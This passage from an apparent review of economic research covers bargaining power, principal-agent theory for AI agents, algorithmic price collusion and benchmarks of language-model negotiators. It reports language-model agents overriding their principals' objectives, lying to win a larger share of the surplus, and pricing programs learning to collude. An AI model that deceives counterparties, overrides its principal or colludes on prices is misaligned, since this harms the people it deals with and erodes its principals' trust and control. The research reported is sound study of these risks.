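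When a negotiation proceeds through a series of deals, an agent must also judge each deal by assuming what the others will do later. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) simulates parties that make binding commitments over many rounds and receive their payoffs only at the end. It compares agents that look only at the immediate payoff, agents that expect their favored goals to succeed anyway, and agents that expect others to do any harm they can credibly threaten. None was best in every type of game, so a ranking of negotiators can depend on which games the tester chose.

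### Who makes the offer in principal-agent models

Economists have a separate theory for the relationship between a principal and an agent. In the standard version, which *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) sets out, the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a contract that ties pay to results. If the agent accepts, it takes an action that the principal cannot see. The agent cannot negotiate the terms, so its only advantage is what it can hide from the principal.

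In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that principal-agent theory suits systems in which one AI agent delegates work to others, because a sub-agent may have read documents that its supervisor never sees. They distinguish this kind of hidden information ("adverse selection") from hidden actions ("moral hazard"). The agent in their introductory example has very little power. He works in a gold mine and has no alternative, not even unemployment, so the owner alone sets his pay.

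Who makes the offer can determine whether the agent works carefully. Suppose a human broker can sell the bicycle to an ordinary buyer or find one who pays 50 dollars more. He finds the better buyer two times out of three if he is careful and one time out of three if he is careless. Being careful costs him 10 dollars' worth of effort and adds about 17 dollars to the average sale price, so it is worth doing. But the seller cannot see whether he is careful, and she can reward him but not charge or fine him. To make him careful, she would have to promise a bonus of 30 dollars for finding the better buyer, because care only raises his chance of earning it from one in three to two in three. That bonus would cost her 20 dollars on average, more than the 17 she would gain, so she offers none and the broker is careless. If the broker makes the offer instead, he can ask for the entire extra 50 dollars,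 which makes care worth his effort.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), which designs contracts between users and providers of AI text generation, explicitly assumes that users have the power to negotiate a favorable contract. The paper defends this assumption for large business clients but concedes that it may not fit consumers who subscribe at a posted price. According to *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), most contract models for AI also cover only a single transaction, so they leave out any power an agent gains from its reputation or its memory of earlier work.

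Researchers dispute whether the theory applies to very capable agents. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson replied to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that AI systems would pursue easily measured goals and gain influence until people lost control. Hanson argued that economists have studied agents' failures at length without finding that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models usually treat the agent as perfectly rational, yet it earns only modest "agency rents", meaning pay beyond what is needed to hire it. Hanson compared the principal to a twelve-year-old monarch, who is not obviously worse off with more capable ministers.

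Critics object that these models normally assume the principal knows every action the agent could take, which assumes away the main danger of a more capable agent. Suppose the bicycle's seller promises her agent a quarter of any price above 60 dollars. She expects it to haggle the price up to 80 dollars, which would leave her a gain of 35 after paying the agent 5. Instead, the agent promises the buyer free repairs for life and sells at 100 dollars. The agent earns 10, but if the repairs cost the seller 60 dollars on average, she loses 10 on the sale. A model that lists only "haggle" and "don't haggle" would predict a gain for her.

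The critics also object that most of the theory assumes that courts enforce contracts, which they may be unable to do against a powerful AI system. They add that results for one type of task often fail to carry over to another, and that agency rents measure what an agent takes from its job but not what it does with those resources later.

Hanson responded that human principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, and that economists could model this unawareness. Another defense is that an AI system's "contract" may be the goals its developers train into it, which no court would have to enforce. But training does not guarantee that the system acquires the intended goals. One commenter on Hanson's post pointed to an experiment by Phelps and Ranson (2023), in which agents built on the early models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple shopping task.

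The critics are right that a model cannot show that an action is harmless if it omits that action. The theory is still useful when the principal knows the agent's options, as with an agent that can only name a price. It also explains why hidden information and difficult monitoring can raise an agent's rents, and why competition can lower them. A company that can replace its agent with an equally good one from another vendor has little reason to overpay.

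Kolt is more confident in *Governing AI Agents*, which counts principal-agent theory among the "robust analytic frameworks" for AI agents. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) uses the theory of contracts that do not cover every situation, which is closer to the seller's problem with the free repairs. Few models make the principal the less capable party. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the principal and agent disagree about how the world works, but the principal is the one who is right.

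### Separating capability from alignment

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) measures capability directly. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a car, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or by 2 on the beach road.

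Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each of which equals 1 at its best:

- Individual alignment is the similarity between an agent's preferences and its principal's. The calculation puts both sets of payoffs on a common scale and subtracts half the distance between them from 1, so opposite preferences score 0. A car that prefers the motorway is poorly aligned with a passenger who wants to see the sea.
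- Individual capability is how close an agent comes to its best reply to the others. If the other car takes the motorway, this car gets 3 by joining it and 2 on the beach road. A car that chooses at random gets 2.5 on average, halfway between worst and best, and scores 0.5.
- Collective alignment is how closely the agents' preferences match the interests of the whole group, with more weight on agents that have more at stake.
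- Collective capability is how much of the loss from selfish behavior the agents avoid by cooperating. Two selfish cars both take the motorway and get 3 each. If they split up, they get 6 and 2, an average of 4. Fully capable cars that average 3.5 have avoided half the loss and score 0.5.

The main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best they could have had:

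loss ≤ A + r × [(w0 − wε) + (1 − CC) × (w* − w0)] + R

A grows with the misalignment between principals and agents, and r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units. The agents' best possible average payoff is w*. Their worst average payoff in equilibrium is w0 if they never make mistakes, and wε given their actual individual capabilities. CC is collective capability. R corrects for conflicts between the agents and for differences in how their payoffs translate into their principals' payoffs.

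If the cars' goals exactly match their passengers' and the cars make no individual mistakes, only one term remains, and the loss is at most (1 − CC) × (4 − 3). With no collective capability, each passenger loses 1 on average even though each car serves its own passenger perfectly. Sourbut and colleagues also prove that in some games, slight individual mistakes can push the average down almost to its worst possible level.

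In randomly generated games used to test the theory, the principals' average payoff rose with each measure when the others were held at 0.9. Alignment mattered more than capability in games with about ten outcomes, where coordination is easy. Alignment was also easier to estimate from data, because estimating capability requires comparing what agents achieved with what they could have achieved, and observing them both alone and together.

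The theorem concerns the average payoff, which does not reveal exploitation. If a more capable seller's agent raises the bicycle's price from 70 dollars to 85, the buyer loses 15, but the principals' average gain is still 30. The units in which agents count their payoffs can also act as a hidden bargaining weight. If the seller's agent scores each dollar as 10 points and the buyer's agent scores it as 1, two agents that maximize their combined points will agree on a price of 100, which gives the seller the entire gain even though both agents are perfectly aligned with their principals.

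### When a simple assumption is harmless

An equal split is a safe assumption when only the total surplus matters, trade is certain, and nobody's earlier decisions depend on their share. In the games that Yao and colleagues ran without a contract, buyers paid almost nothing, so a model that assumed an equal split would have been badly wrong about the price. It would still have correctly predicted that every game would end in a sale and that sellers would not adapt, because half of the $12,000 that adapting would add is less than its $8,000 cost. If adapting had cost $5,000, the model would have predicted that sellers would adapt, but a seller who expected to be paid almost nothing would still have refused.

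A modeler can check whether a conclusion depends on the assumed split by finding the share at which the conclusion changes. The seller profits from the child seat only if he gets more than 60 percent of the value it adds, which is close enough to an equal split that a small change in the assumption could reverse the conclusion. If a step costs 30 dollars and adds 500 dollars of value, the seller needs only 6 percent to break even, so the conclusion holds under almost any assumed split.

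Competition can also make the assumption about bargaining power unimportant. In a market with 100 right gloves and 101 left gloves where everyone can trade freely, rival offers determine the price, whatever bargaining weights a modeler assigns to each pair of traders.

Whether collusion between the two bicycle shops reduces total surplus depends on how much their customers are willing to pay. If the shops raise the price from their cost of 40 dollars to 90 and all ten weekly customers still buy, the total surplus stays at 600 dollars a week. But if five of the customers would pay no more than 80 dollars, they leave, and 200 dollars of surplus a week is lost.

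## Theory and simulation of collusion between pricing algorithms

The two bicycle shops that tacitly hold their price at 90 dollars earn 250 dollars a week each, and either could earn almost 500 dollars in a single week by cutting its price slightly. A shop will keep its price at 90 dollars only if it expects the other to respond to a cut and cares enough about its profits in later weeks.

### How patience keeps prices up

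Suppose each shop charges 90 dollars as long as the other does. After any cut, both return permanently to the competitive price of about 40 dollars, where they earn almost nothing. Let d be a shop's weekly discount factor, the value today of a dollar earned a week later. The profit of a shop that never cuts is worth 250 + 250d + 250d² + … = 250/(1 − d) dollars today. A shop that cuts earns about 500 dollars once and almost nothing afterwards. Keeping the price does at least as well as cutting if 250/(1 − d) is at least 500, which requires d to be at least 0.5.

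If n identical sellers share a joint profit P equally, each compares P/(n(1 − d)) from staying with P from cutting. Collusion can last only if

d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) derive this condition in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, and explain why it depends on the number of sellers. With more sellers, each has a smaller share to lose and more customers to take from the others, so the threshold rises from 0.5 for two sellers to 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. The size of the profit cancels out, so in this simple market the same patience can support any price up to the monopoly price.

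The shops also have to be willing to carry out the threat. They would be willing to go back to competition, because once one shop charges about 40 dollars, the other gains nothing by charging more. A price war below cost would hurt a cheater more, but the shop that starts it also loses money, so it needs a long-term reason to start one.

These thresholds are easier to meet than they look. If the discount factor only reflects interest, eight sellers can collude as long as the interest rate is below 14 percent per period. A period is the time rivals need to respond, which may be a day or less for pricing software. No ordinary firm pays 14 percent interest a day, so impatience alone would rarely stop eight such sellers from colluding.

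Missed price cuts are a more serious obstacle. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) models sellers that detect a rival's cut only some of the time. With the bicycle shops' profits, its formula gives a threshold of 0.5 if the rival always notices a cut, 0.67 if it notices half the time and 0.91 if it notices one cut in ten. A seller is therefore more tempted to cut its price when its rival has poor data.

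Better forecasting software can also make collusion harder to sustain. Suppose both shops forecast that 20 customers will come this week and ten in every later week. Cutting the price now brings in almost 1,000 dollars instead of 500, while each later week of collusion is still worth 250. The threshold rises to 0.67, so two shops with a discount factor of 0.6 would collude in an ordinary week but not in this one. *Collusion by Algorithm* (2019) analyzes this effect and finds that better forecasts can lower prices overall, even though they also help colluding sellers match their prices to demand.

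### The smallest share a colluder will accept

Sellers need not share the joint profit P equally. If a seller with patience d gets a fraction s of it, keeping the price high is worth sP/(1 − d) and cutting it is worth P. The seller therefore keeps the price high only if its share s is at least 1 − d.

With the same discount factors of 0.9 and 0.6, the patient shop needs at least 10 percent of the joint profit to keep colluding, and the impatient shop needs at least 40 percent, or 200 of the 500 dollars a week. When a seller and a buyer with these discount factors bargained by alternating offers, the impatient side got only about 13 percent. With that share, the impatient shop would earn 65 dollars a week, which it values at about 163 dollars in total, so it would cut its price and take almost 500 dollars now.

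Impatience weakens a party in a bargain because the other side can wait. But it protects a seller who is colluding with a more patient one, because the patient seller can keep its own profit only if the impatient seller also wants to continue colluding.

The two minimum shares add up to half the profit, so the sellers still have to bargain over the other half. In *Bargaining in Collusive Markets*, Andersson (2006) has two sellers make alternating offers before they start to collude, and every offer must give both of them enough to keep colluding. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.6, the impatient seller gets its minimum share, 40 percent, if the patient seller makes the first offer. If the impatient seller goes first, it gets 46 percent. The patient seller accepts the remaining 54 percent because the 60 percent it could get by refusing would come a round later and is worth only 54 percent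 now.

*Collusion among asymmetric firms* (Harrington, 1989) applies Nash's rule instead. According to Andersson, this gives each seller half whenever their discount factors are above 0.5, because Harrington's setup removes patience from the calculation. The impatient seller's share therefore ranges from 40 to 50 percent, depending on the bargaining model. Real cartels struggle to agree on a division even when they can meet and talk. Andersson cites a survey by Levenstein and Suslow (2002), in which bargaining problems ended about a quarter of cartel episodes and were a much more common cause of collapse than secret cheating.

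Since the shares must add up to one, collusion is possible only if the minimum shares add up to no more than one. For n sellers, this means that their average discount factor must be at least 1 − 1/n. *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* (Obara and Zincenko, 2017) proves that collusion depends on the sellers' average patience, even when they have limited capacity. Two shops with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.3 could collude if the impatient one got a share of at least 70 percent.

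An analyst who assumed equal shares would conclude that these two shops must compete, because 0.3 is below 0.5. In the model by Keppo and colleagues, both colluding sellers charge the same price and get the same profit, so one impatient seller is enough to prevent collusion. Equal shares may still be realistic for shops that never communicate, because identical shops with identical prices tend to attract equal numbers of customers, and a 70-30 split would require the patient shop to turn some away. Shares can also change over time. Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, derives a path on which the impatient firms start with the largest share and gradually cede it to the patient ones.

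Obara and Zincenko write that firms differ in patience because some pay more to borrow and some have managers whose salaries depend on short-term results. The principal of an AI agent can also write impatience into the agent's instructions. If the other side believes those instructions, an agent told to care mainly about this week's profit can claim a larger share of the gains from collusion. But if both agents act on a discount factor of 0.4, each needs 60 percent of the gains, so no division satisfies both and the price falls to cost.

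### Programs that learned to punish

Theory shows that high prices can last, but not that sellers will reach them. The competitive price is stable too, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory says little about which outcome an industry will settle on. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, looked for an answer by simulation. They had simple learning programs set prices against each other and measured the result with a profit-gain index:

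index = (π − πN)/(πM − πN).

Here π is the sellers' average profit, πN is their profit at the competitive price and πM is their profit at the monopoly price. The index is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. For the bicycle shops, πN is about zero and πM is 300 dollars a week. A price of 90 dollars gives a profit of 250 dollars a week, so the index is 0.83.

The programs used Q-learning, a method from 1989 that is far simpler than a language model. Each program kept a table estimating the long-run profit from charging each possible price, given the two sellers' prices in the previous period. With 15 possible prices for each seller, the table had 3,375 entries. After each period, the program moved the entry for the price it had just charged part of the way towards a new estimate based on the profit it had earned.

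Suppose a bicycle shop's program has an entry of 4,000 dollars for charging 90 when both shops charged 90 the week before. It charges 90 and earns 250 dollars, and the highest entry for the situation that follows is 5,000. With a discount factor of 0.95, the new estimate is 250 + 0.95 × 5,000, or 5,000 dollars. If the program gives new estimates a weight of 15 percent, the entry rises to 4,150. Most of the time the program charges the price with the highest entry, but sometimes it tries one at random. It does this often at first and almost never later on.

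Calvano and colleagues' simulated sellers offered similar but not identical products that each cost 1 to produce. The competitive price was about 1.47, and the monopoly price about 1.92. The programs had no information about costs, demand or each other, and nobody instructed them to collude. Each experiment had 1,000 separate runs, and a run normally ended once neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods. The average index was between 70 and 90 percent across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation. Calvano and colleagues studied one of these combinations in detail, keeping it fixed while they varied the market.

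| Market | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three identical sellers | 64% |
| Four identical sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, one with a quarter of the other's cost | 71% |
| Two sellers, large random swings in demand | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

A likely reason three or four sellers did worse is that learning gets harder with more sellers. With four, each table has more than 750,000 entries. When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more time to experiment, the index rose to almost 75 percent. Patience cannot explain the difference, because a discount factor of 0.95 is enough to sustain collusion among up to 20 sellers in the simple market with identical products. In the market with unequal costs, the high-cost seller got a disproportionate share of the gain from collusion. This lowered the joint profit, which would have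 been larger if the low-cost seller had sold more.

High profits alone do not prove collusion, so the researchers also tested how the programs reacted to cheating. Once the programs had settled down, they forced one to cut its price for a single period to the most profitable level for that period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and a price war followed. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The program forced to cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95 percent of cases.

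The details of the price war also look like punishment. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further in the next period, which would not happen if they were just drifting back to a resting point. The program whose price had been forced down lowered it as soon as it regained control, while its rival's last price was still high, as if it expected the retaliation. Unlike the bicycle shops in the theory, no pair learned to punish forever. Programs that still experiment would soon cut a price by chance, and permanent punishment would then keep both at low prices.

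### Strategy or poor learning

Critics argue instead that prices are high because the programs never learned how profitable it would be to cut them. Suppose a shop's program tries a price of 89 dollars in a week when a rival happens to be testing 60. It sells nothing, records 89 as a bad price and stops trying it. If the rival later settles on 90, charging 89 would earn the shop almost 500 dollars a week, but its program no longer experiments enough to find this out.

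Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied programs that buy and sell a storable good, including electricity in batteries. The programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, and Abada and Lambin argue that the cause could be imperfect exploration rather than sophistication. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) that programs in this line of research have too little memory to punish a rival, and that their prices stay high only when something limits their exploration. Hansen and colleagues (2021) found a related problem with identical programs that contain no randomness. Both programs always test the same price at the same time, so neither gets data on what happens when it alone charges less.

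The right policy depends on why the programs set high prices. If the cause is poor learning, a firm that buys better software will start to undercut its rivals, and a regulator can speed this up. Abada and Lambin found that intervening while the programs learn, or requiring them to learn separately, can lower prices. If the programs have learned to punish undercutting, better software may make the problem worse.

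Calvano and colleagues anticipated the objection. They calculated the best reply to each program's final strategy and found that both programs were playing it in about half of the runs. On average, a program lost only 0.2 percent of its profit by not playing the best reply. In separate tests, they removed the programs' memory, which makes punishment impossible, and gave future profits much less weight. The index fell sharply in both tests. It fell to 16 percent when the discount factor was 0.35, and the coarse list of prices could account for up to 12 of those 16 points. Programs that had failed to learn should have kept their prices high in these tests too. The evidence that these programs were pricing strategically is therefore strong, though they very rarely had a best reply for every possible situation.

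Another criticism is that real firms using these algorithms would never reach collusion. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined how Q-learning works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. The published version, which appeared online in June 2026, argues that the programs learn to collude too slowly to matter to a firm. Competitors also have to start at the same moment and use the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, even though the first alternative pricing rule considered outperforms that algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues conclude that firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronize their software so closely.

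The programs that Calvano and colleagues tested needed 850,000 periods on average to settle down at the middle of the range of settings. That is about eight years if the programs change prices every five minutes, and more than 2,000 years if they change them once a day. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that such slow learning is a problem, but note that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete and that firms could train their programs in a simulation first.

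They tested how well such training carried over by pairing each trained program with one it had not trained with. The index fell from 85 to about 20 percent, so most of what a program had learned applied only to its original partner. The new pairs then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Advance training is therefore more useful than the initial drop suggests, but at one price change a day, a tenth of the original 850,000 changes would still take more than 200 years.

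The objection is weaker in other settings. In financial markets, programs can interact millions of times within days. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders that use reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, and found that the traders sustained collusive profits without any agreement or communication. Dou, Goldstein and Ji identified two mechanisms and the conditions in which each arises, so a single explanation may not fit every market. Competitors might also end up with the same software without a cartel agreement if they buy it from the same vendor, as in Hadfield and Koh's "backdoor collusion". Agents built on language models can set prices without this long training.

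The two sides partly address different questions. Calvano and colleagues show that simple programs can learn to punish price cuts. Den Boer and colleagues doubt that competing firms would choose such programs and wait for them to learn. Both can be right, in which case the 2020 simulations show that tacit collusion between programs is possible but give little evidence of how often it happens.

### High prices without threats

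Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that prices can be high even when no seller makes threats or fails to maximize its profit, contrary to what many economists have held. In their model, one seller first commits to a "no-regret" learning program. Regret is the difference between what the program earned and what the best single price would have earned over the same period, and a no-regret program brings the average difference down to zero. The second seller then picks its prices at random from a fixed list, regardless of what the first seller does, so it cannot threaten the first seller.

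In the bicycle-shop example, the second shop tosses a coin each week and charges either 69 or 100 dollars. If the first shop's program charges 68 dollars, it wins all ten customers every week and makes a weekly profit of 280 dollars. If it charges 99, it wins them only when the second shop charges 100, but its profit averages 295 dollars a week. The program therefore learns to charge 99. The second shop then sells ten bicycles whenever it charges 69, for an average profit of 145 dollars a week. Customers pay 84 dollars on average, and the profit-gain index is 0.73, although neither shop ever punishes the other.

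The second shop could earn more for a while by always charging 98. But the learning program would learn that 97 now wins every customer, and the shops would start undercutting each other. The second shop therefore has a reason to keep tossing its coin. The program's ability to adapt restrains the second shop much as a threat would, even though nobody designed the program to retaliate.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove more generally that if the first seller uses any no-regret program and the second earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, both get a fixed fraction of the monopoly revenue. The proven fractions are small, but numerical results suggest that buyers can end up paying about 74 percent of the monopoly price when production costs nothing. With a stricter type of learning program, the two strategies can also form a Nash equilibrium, so neither seller would gain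 by switching to another algorithm. The model assumes that total demand is fixed and that the program can see its rival's prices. It also matters that the sellers use different kinds of strategy, because when both use certain common no-regret programs and the cheaper seller gets every customer, prices fall to the competitive level.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) replies that a regulator could still catch the second shop. It proposes an audit based on "calibrated regret", which asks, for each price a seller has used, whether a different price would have earned more on the same occasions. The first shop passes because no other price would have beaten 99 against the coin toss. The second shop fails because it earned 290 dollars in the weeks when it charged 69 and nothing in the weeks when it charged 100, while a price of 98 would have earned 580 every week against a rival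 at 99. The two sellers cannot both pass the audit in the long run while they keep prices above the competitive level.

This shows how to rule out high prices, while Arunachaleswaran and colleagues asked what causes them. The audit works only if the regulator examines every seller, because the learning program looks innocent when examined alone. Failing the audit is also weak evidence of intent, because a shop that set its prices carelessly could fail too. The $580 a week that the second shop supposedly gave up would have been available only until the other shop's program adapted.

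## Experiments in which models of different capability negotiate

Unlike the pricing programs in these simulations, an agent built on a language model already has general skills when it first negotiates, and some models are more skilled than others. Researchers measure how much this difference matters by giving different models the same task.

### Three games and more than 30 models

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, with over 5,000 games and more than 30 models. The paper uses two measures of capability. The first is a model's Elo rating on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of the votes between them. These ratings reflect how much people like a model's answers to all kinds of questions, so they may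 not predict success in bargaining. The second measure is the number of reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while working on a problem before it answers.

The agents negotiated over several turns in each of three games. In item allocation they divided items, in treaty bargaining they settled the terms of a treaty, and in participatory budgeting they decided which shared projects to pay for. Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of agents, up to ten, and how strongly the agents' interests conflicted. For example, two agents might divide a desk and a lamp. If one values the desk at 80 and the lamp at 20, and the other values them the opposite way, both can get 80. If both value the desk at 80 and the lamp at 20, the agent who gets the desk gains four times as much as the one who gets the lamp.

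More capable agents raised the total value of the agreements but also took more from weaker agents, so the weaker side can end up with less even when the total grows. For example, two mediocre agents might split 100 dollars equally. If a better agent replaces one of them, finds a deal worth 120 dollars and keeps 75, the other side's gain falls from 50 to 45. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, a change that benefits someone and leaves nobody worse off.

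A Princeton senior thesis version of the study (2026) judges whether a share is unfair by comparing each outcome with a fair division. For items and accords, the fair division is Nash's solution. For budgeting, it is Lindahl cost sharing, in which people pay for a project in proportion to what it is worth to them. If a 90-dollar bicycle rack is worth 100 dollars to one neighbor and 50 to another, they should pay 60 and 30 dollars. An agent that gets the second neighbor to pay 45 dollars has taken 15 dollars too much.

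Zhang and colleagues report that play turns from fair to exploitative within the range of current frontier models, so the problem does not depend on future models. However, an unfair division is not enough to show exploitation, if that means taking more than an equally strong agent would. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract experiment, two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave the buyer 91 percent of the surplus, even though they were equally capable. Better evidence of exploitation is that the stronger agents' gains grew as Zhang and colleagues raised capability, because an advantage built into a role would not grow with capability.

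Treaty bargaining remained more stable than the other games when agents differed in capability. A plausible reason is that negotiators can often compromise on a treaty term, such as by setting a tariff at 5 percent instead of 0 or 10, whereas an item such as a desk must go entirely to one side. The more stable outcomes were not necessarily fair, however. In the thesis, signs of exploitation were strongest in item allocation and accords, while in budgeting the agents' main difficulty was coordinating on projects when money was scarce. Its preliminary games with more than two players suggest that a capable agent's advantage can persist or even grow through coalitions and focal points, which are options that stand out enough for everyone to expect the others to choose them.

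*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports, however, that the effect of capability became non-monotone when competition was high, meaning that a step up in capability could make results worse. More reasoning tokens did not reliably help either. Similarly, when Liang and Xu set OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to low, medium and high reasoning effort, they found that more effort shortened the negotiations but did not significantly change the total surplus or its division.

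One explanation is that extra calculation helps an agent work out what an offer is worth, which a strong model can already do, but does little to help it predict how the other side will react. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the extra computation to predict the opponent instead. A second model learns to imitate the opponent's average behavior so far, and the agent plans against that imitation. The idea comes from smooth fictitious play, an older method in which a player mostly chooses the best reply to what the opponent has done on average. The approach needs repeated encounters, so it suits a company that negotiates with the same supplier every month better than someone making a single purchase.

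### Business-school cases and added scaffolding

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapted cases from MBA negotiation courses. It started with 326 models and kept only those that could walk away when no worthwhile deal existed and could complete a complicated deal without errors. After some later additions, the final set had 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4. The screening removed the weakest negotiators, so the gaps among the 13 probably understate the risk to a firm that picks a model carelessly.

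The agents exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds, and each keeps its payoffs and outside option private. In one case they negotiate only the price of a service. Other cases involve several terms, such as the salary, start date and location in a job offer. A recruiter who cares little about the start date can concede it in return for a lower salary, so a skilled pair can increase the surplus as well as divide it.

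To rank the models, Zhu, Cui and colleagues estimate a skill number θ for each from all the games together. The share they expect for side 1 is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), with η = (θ1 − θ2) + f + r,

where f adjusts for who speaks first and r for any advantage that the case gives to side 1's role. If neither adjustment matters and side 1's skill is higher by 0.5, it should get about 62 percent of the surplus. If its role is worth −0.5, it should get only half. Actual results scatter around this expected share. The method uses the size of each share, where a win-loss ranking would treat 51 percent and 90 percent alike. Unlike a chess-style rating that changes after every game, it also gives the same answer whatever order the games come in.

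GPT-5 was clearly the best at haggling over price, but the top models were too close to rank in the cases with several terms. Zhu, Cui and colleagues then added scaffolding, software around the model that structures its work. One module tracks the negotiation and what the other side seems to want, and another sets goals and tactics for each round. The table shows what share of the largest possible joint gain two copies of the same model achieved when negotiating a job offer. Twenty-three pairs of MBA students averaged 87.4 percent on the same case.

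| Model | Without scaffolding | With scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Scaffolding helped weaker models against other models too. In the cases with several terms, Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 rose from 12th place to 7th and Grok-3-mini from 11th to 8th. Some of what looks like weak bargaining skill is therefore poor bookkeeping, which a firm can fix without buying a better model. But the extra text from scaffolding seems to overload some models. In the same cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated its payoffs correctly 80 percent of the time without scaffolding and 57 percent with it.

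Ranking agents by their share of the surplus also rewards lying. Another language model checked the transcripts for lies, and the researchers validated its judgments against those of people and other models. An agent whose lie rate exceeded its opponent's by one standard deviation got about 1.9 percentage points more of the surplus. A principal who will deal with the same people again might therefore not want the agent that scores best. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue, since claims about costs or rival quotes are hard to check. The lie rate of OpenAI's o4-mini was 6 percent when several terms were at stake and 47 percent when only price was.

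The type of case also mattered when the opponents were people. GPT-5 got 60 percent of the surplus against trained students in a negotiation over the price of a property. In a job negotiation, with scaffolding, it got 46 percent, which was not significantly different from half.

### Supply contracts against a theoretical benchmark

PieArena compares models with each other, whereas Liang and Xu also compare them with what fully rational bargainers would do. In their experiment, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Demand averages either 80 or 40 units, and only the buyer knows which. The two agents have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

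The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule after every offer. The seller can learn about demand by, for example, opening with a contract that only a buyer with high demand would accept. Rational bargainers need 1.25 rounds on average. The table compares them with nine models in three tiers, each negotiating with a copy of itself.

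| | Reached a deal | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus | Share left after the cost of delay | Deals that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Rational benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | none |

More capable models found better contracts but took longer. When sellers went first, they proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the two possible levels of demand, instead of making an offer that would reveal the true level. The agents then had to trade proposals to work towards a suitable quantity.

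The flagship models lose their advantage when delay reduces the value of a deal. Qwen3-Max took 3.75 rounds and kept 51 percent of the possible surplus, less than any baseline model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model in the baseline tier, took 2.45 rounds and kept 79 percent. The size of this loss depends on the experiment's discount factors, which reduce a deal's value by 10 to 60 percent per round. Few real principals would lose that much in the seconds a round takes, so Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test. But if a firm's staff must approve every counteroffer, two more rounds could delay a deal by two weeks.

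The deals that lost money are a more practical concern, because the prompts told both agents to refuse them. Two models that do not reason before answering account for nearly all of these deals. GPT-4o-mini made such a deal in 36 percent of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20 percent, compared with 3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does reason. In about four out of five of the money-losing deals, the buyer paid more than the goods would bring in on average. The seller only has to check that the payment covers its costs, but the buyer has to estimate sales when demand is uncertain. Both unreliable models date from 2024, so these rates do not describe current flagship models, but cheap older models can stay in business software for years. A short program that checks the expected profit before an agent accepts a deal would catch such errors.

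Liang and Xu also had GPT-5.2 negotiate with the smaller GPT-5-mini, and the more capable model bargained better as both seller and buyer. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 when it sold to GPT-5-mini, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini when it sold to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also held out about 0.4 rounds longer as the seller. As the buyer, it got a larger share than GPT-5-mini got from a copy of itself.

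### Weak agents in a consumer market

*The Automated but Risky Game*, by Zhu and colleagues, estimates the financial cost of using the weaker agent in a simulated market. The nine models it tests are all old now. The newest, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, came out in spring 2025, and the oldest, GPT-3.5, powered the original ChatGPT in 2022. Both agents know the retail price. The buyer's agent also knows its budget, and the seller's agent also knows the wholesale cost. They can haggle for up to 30 rounds.

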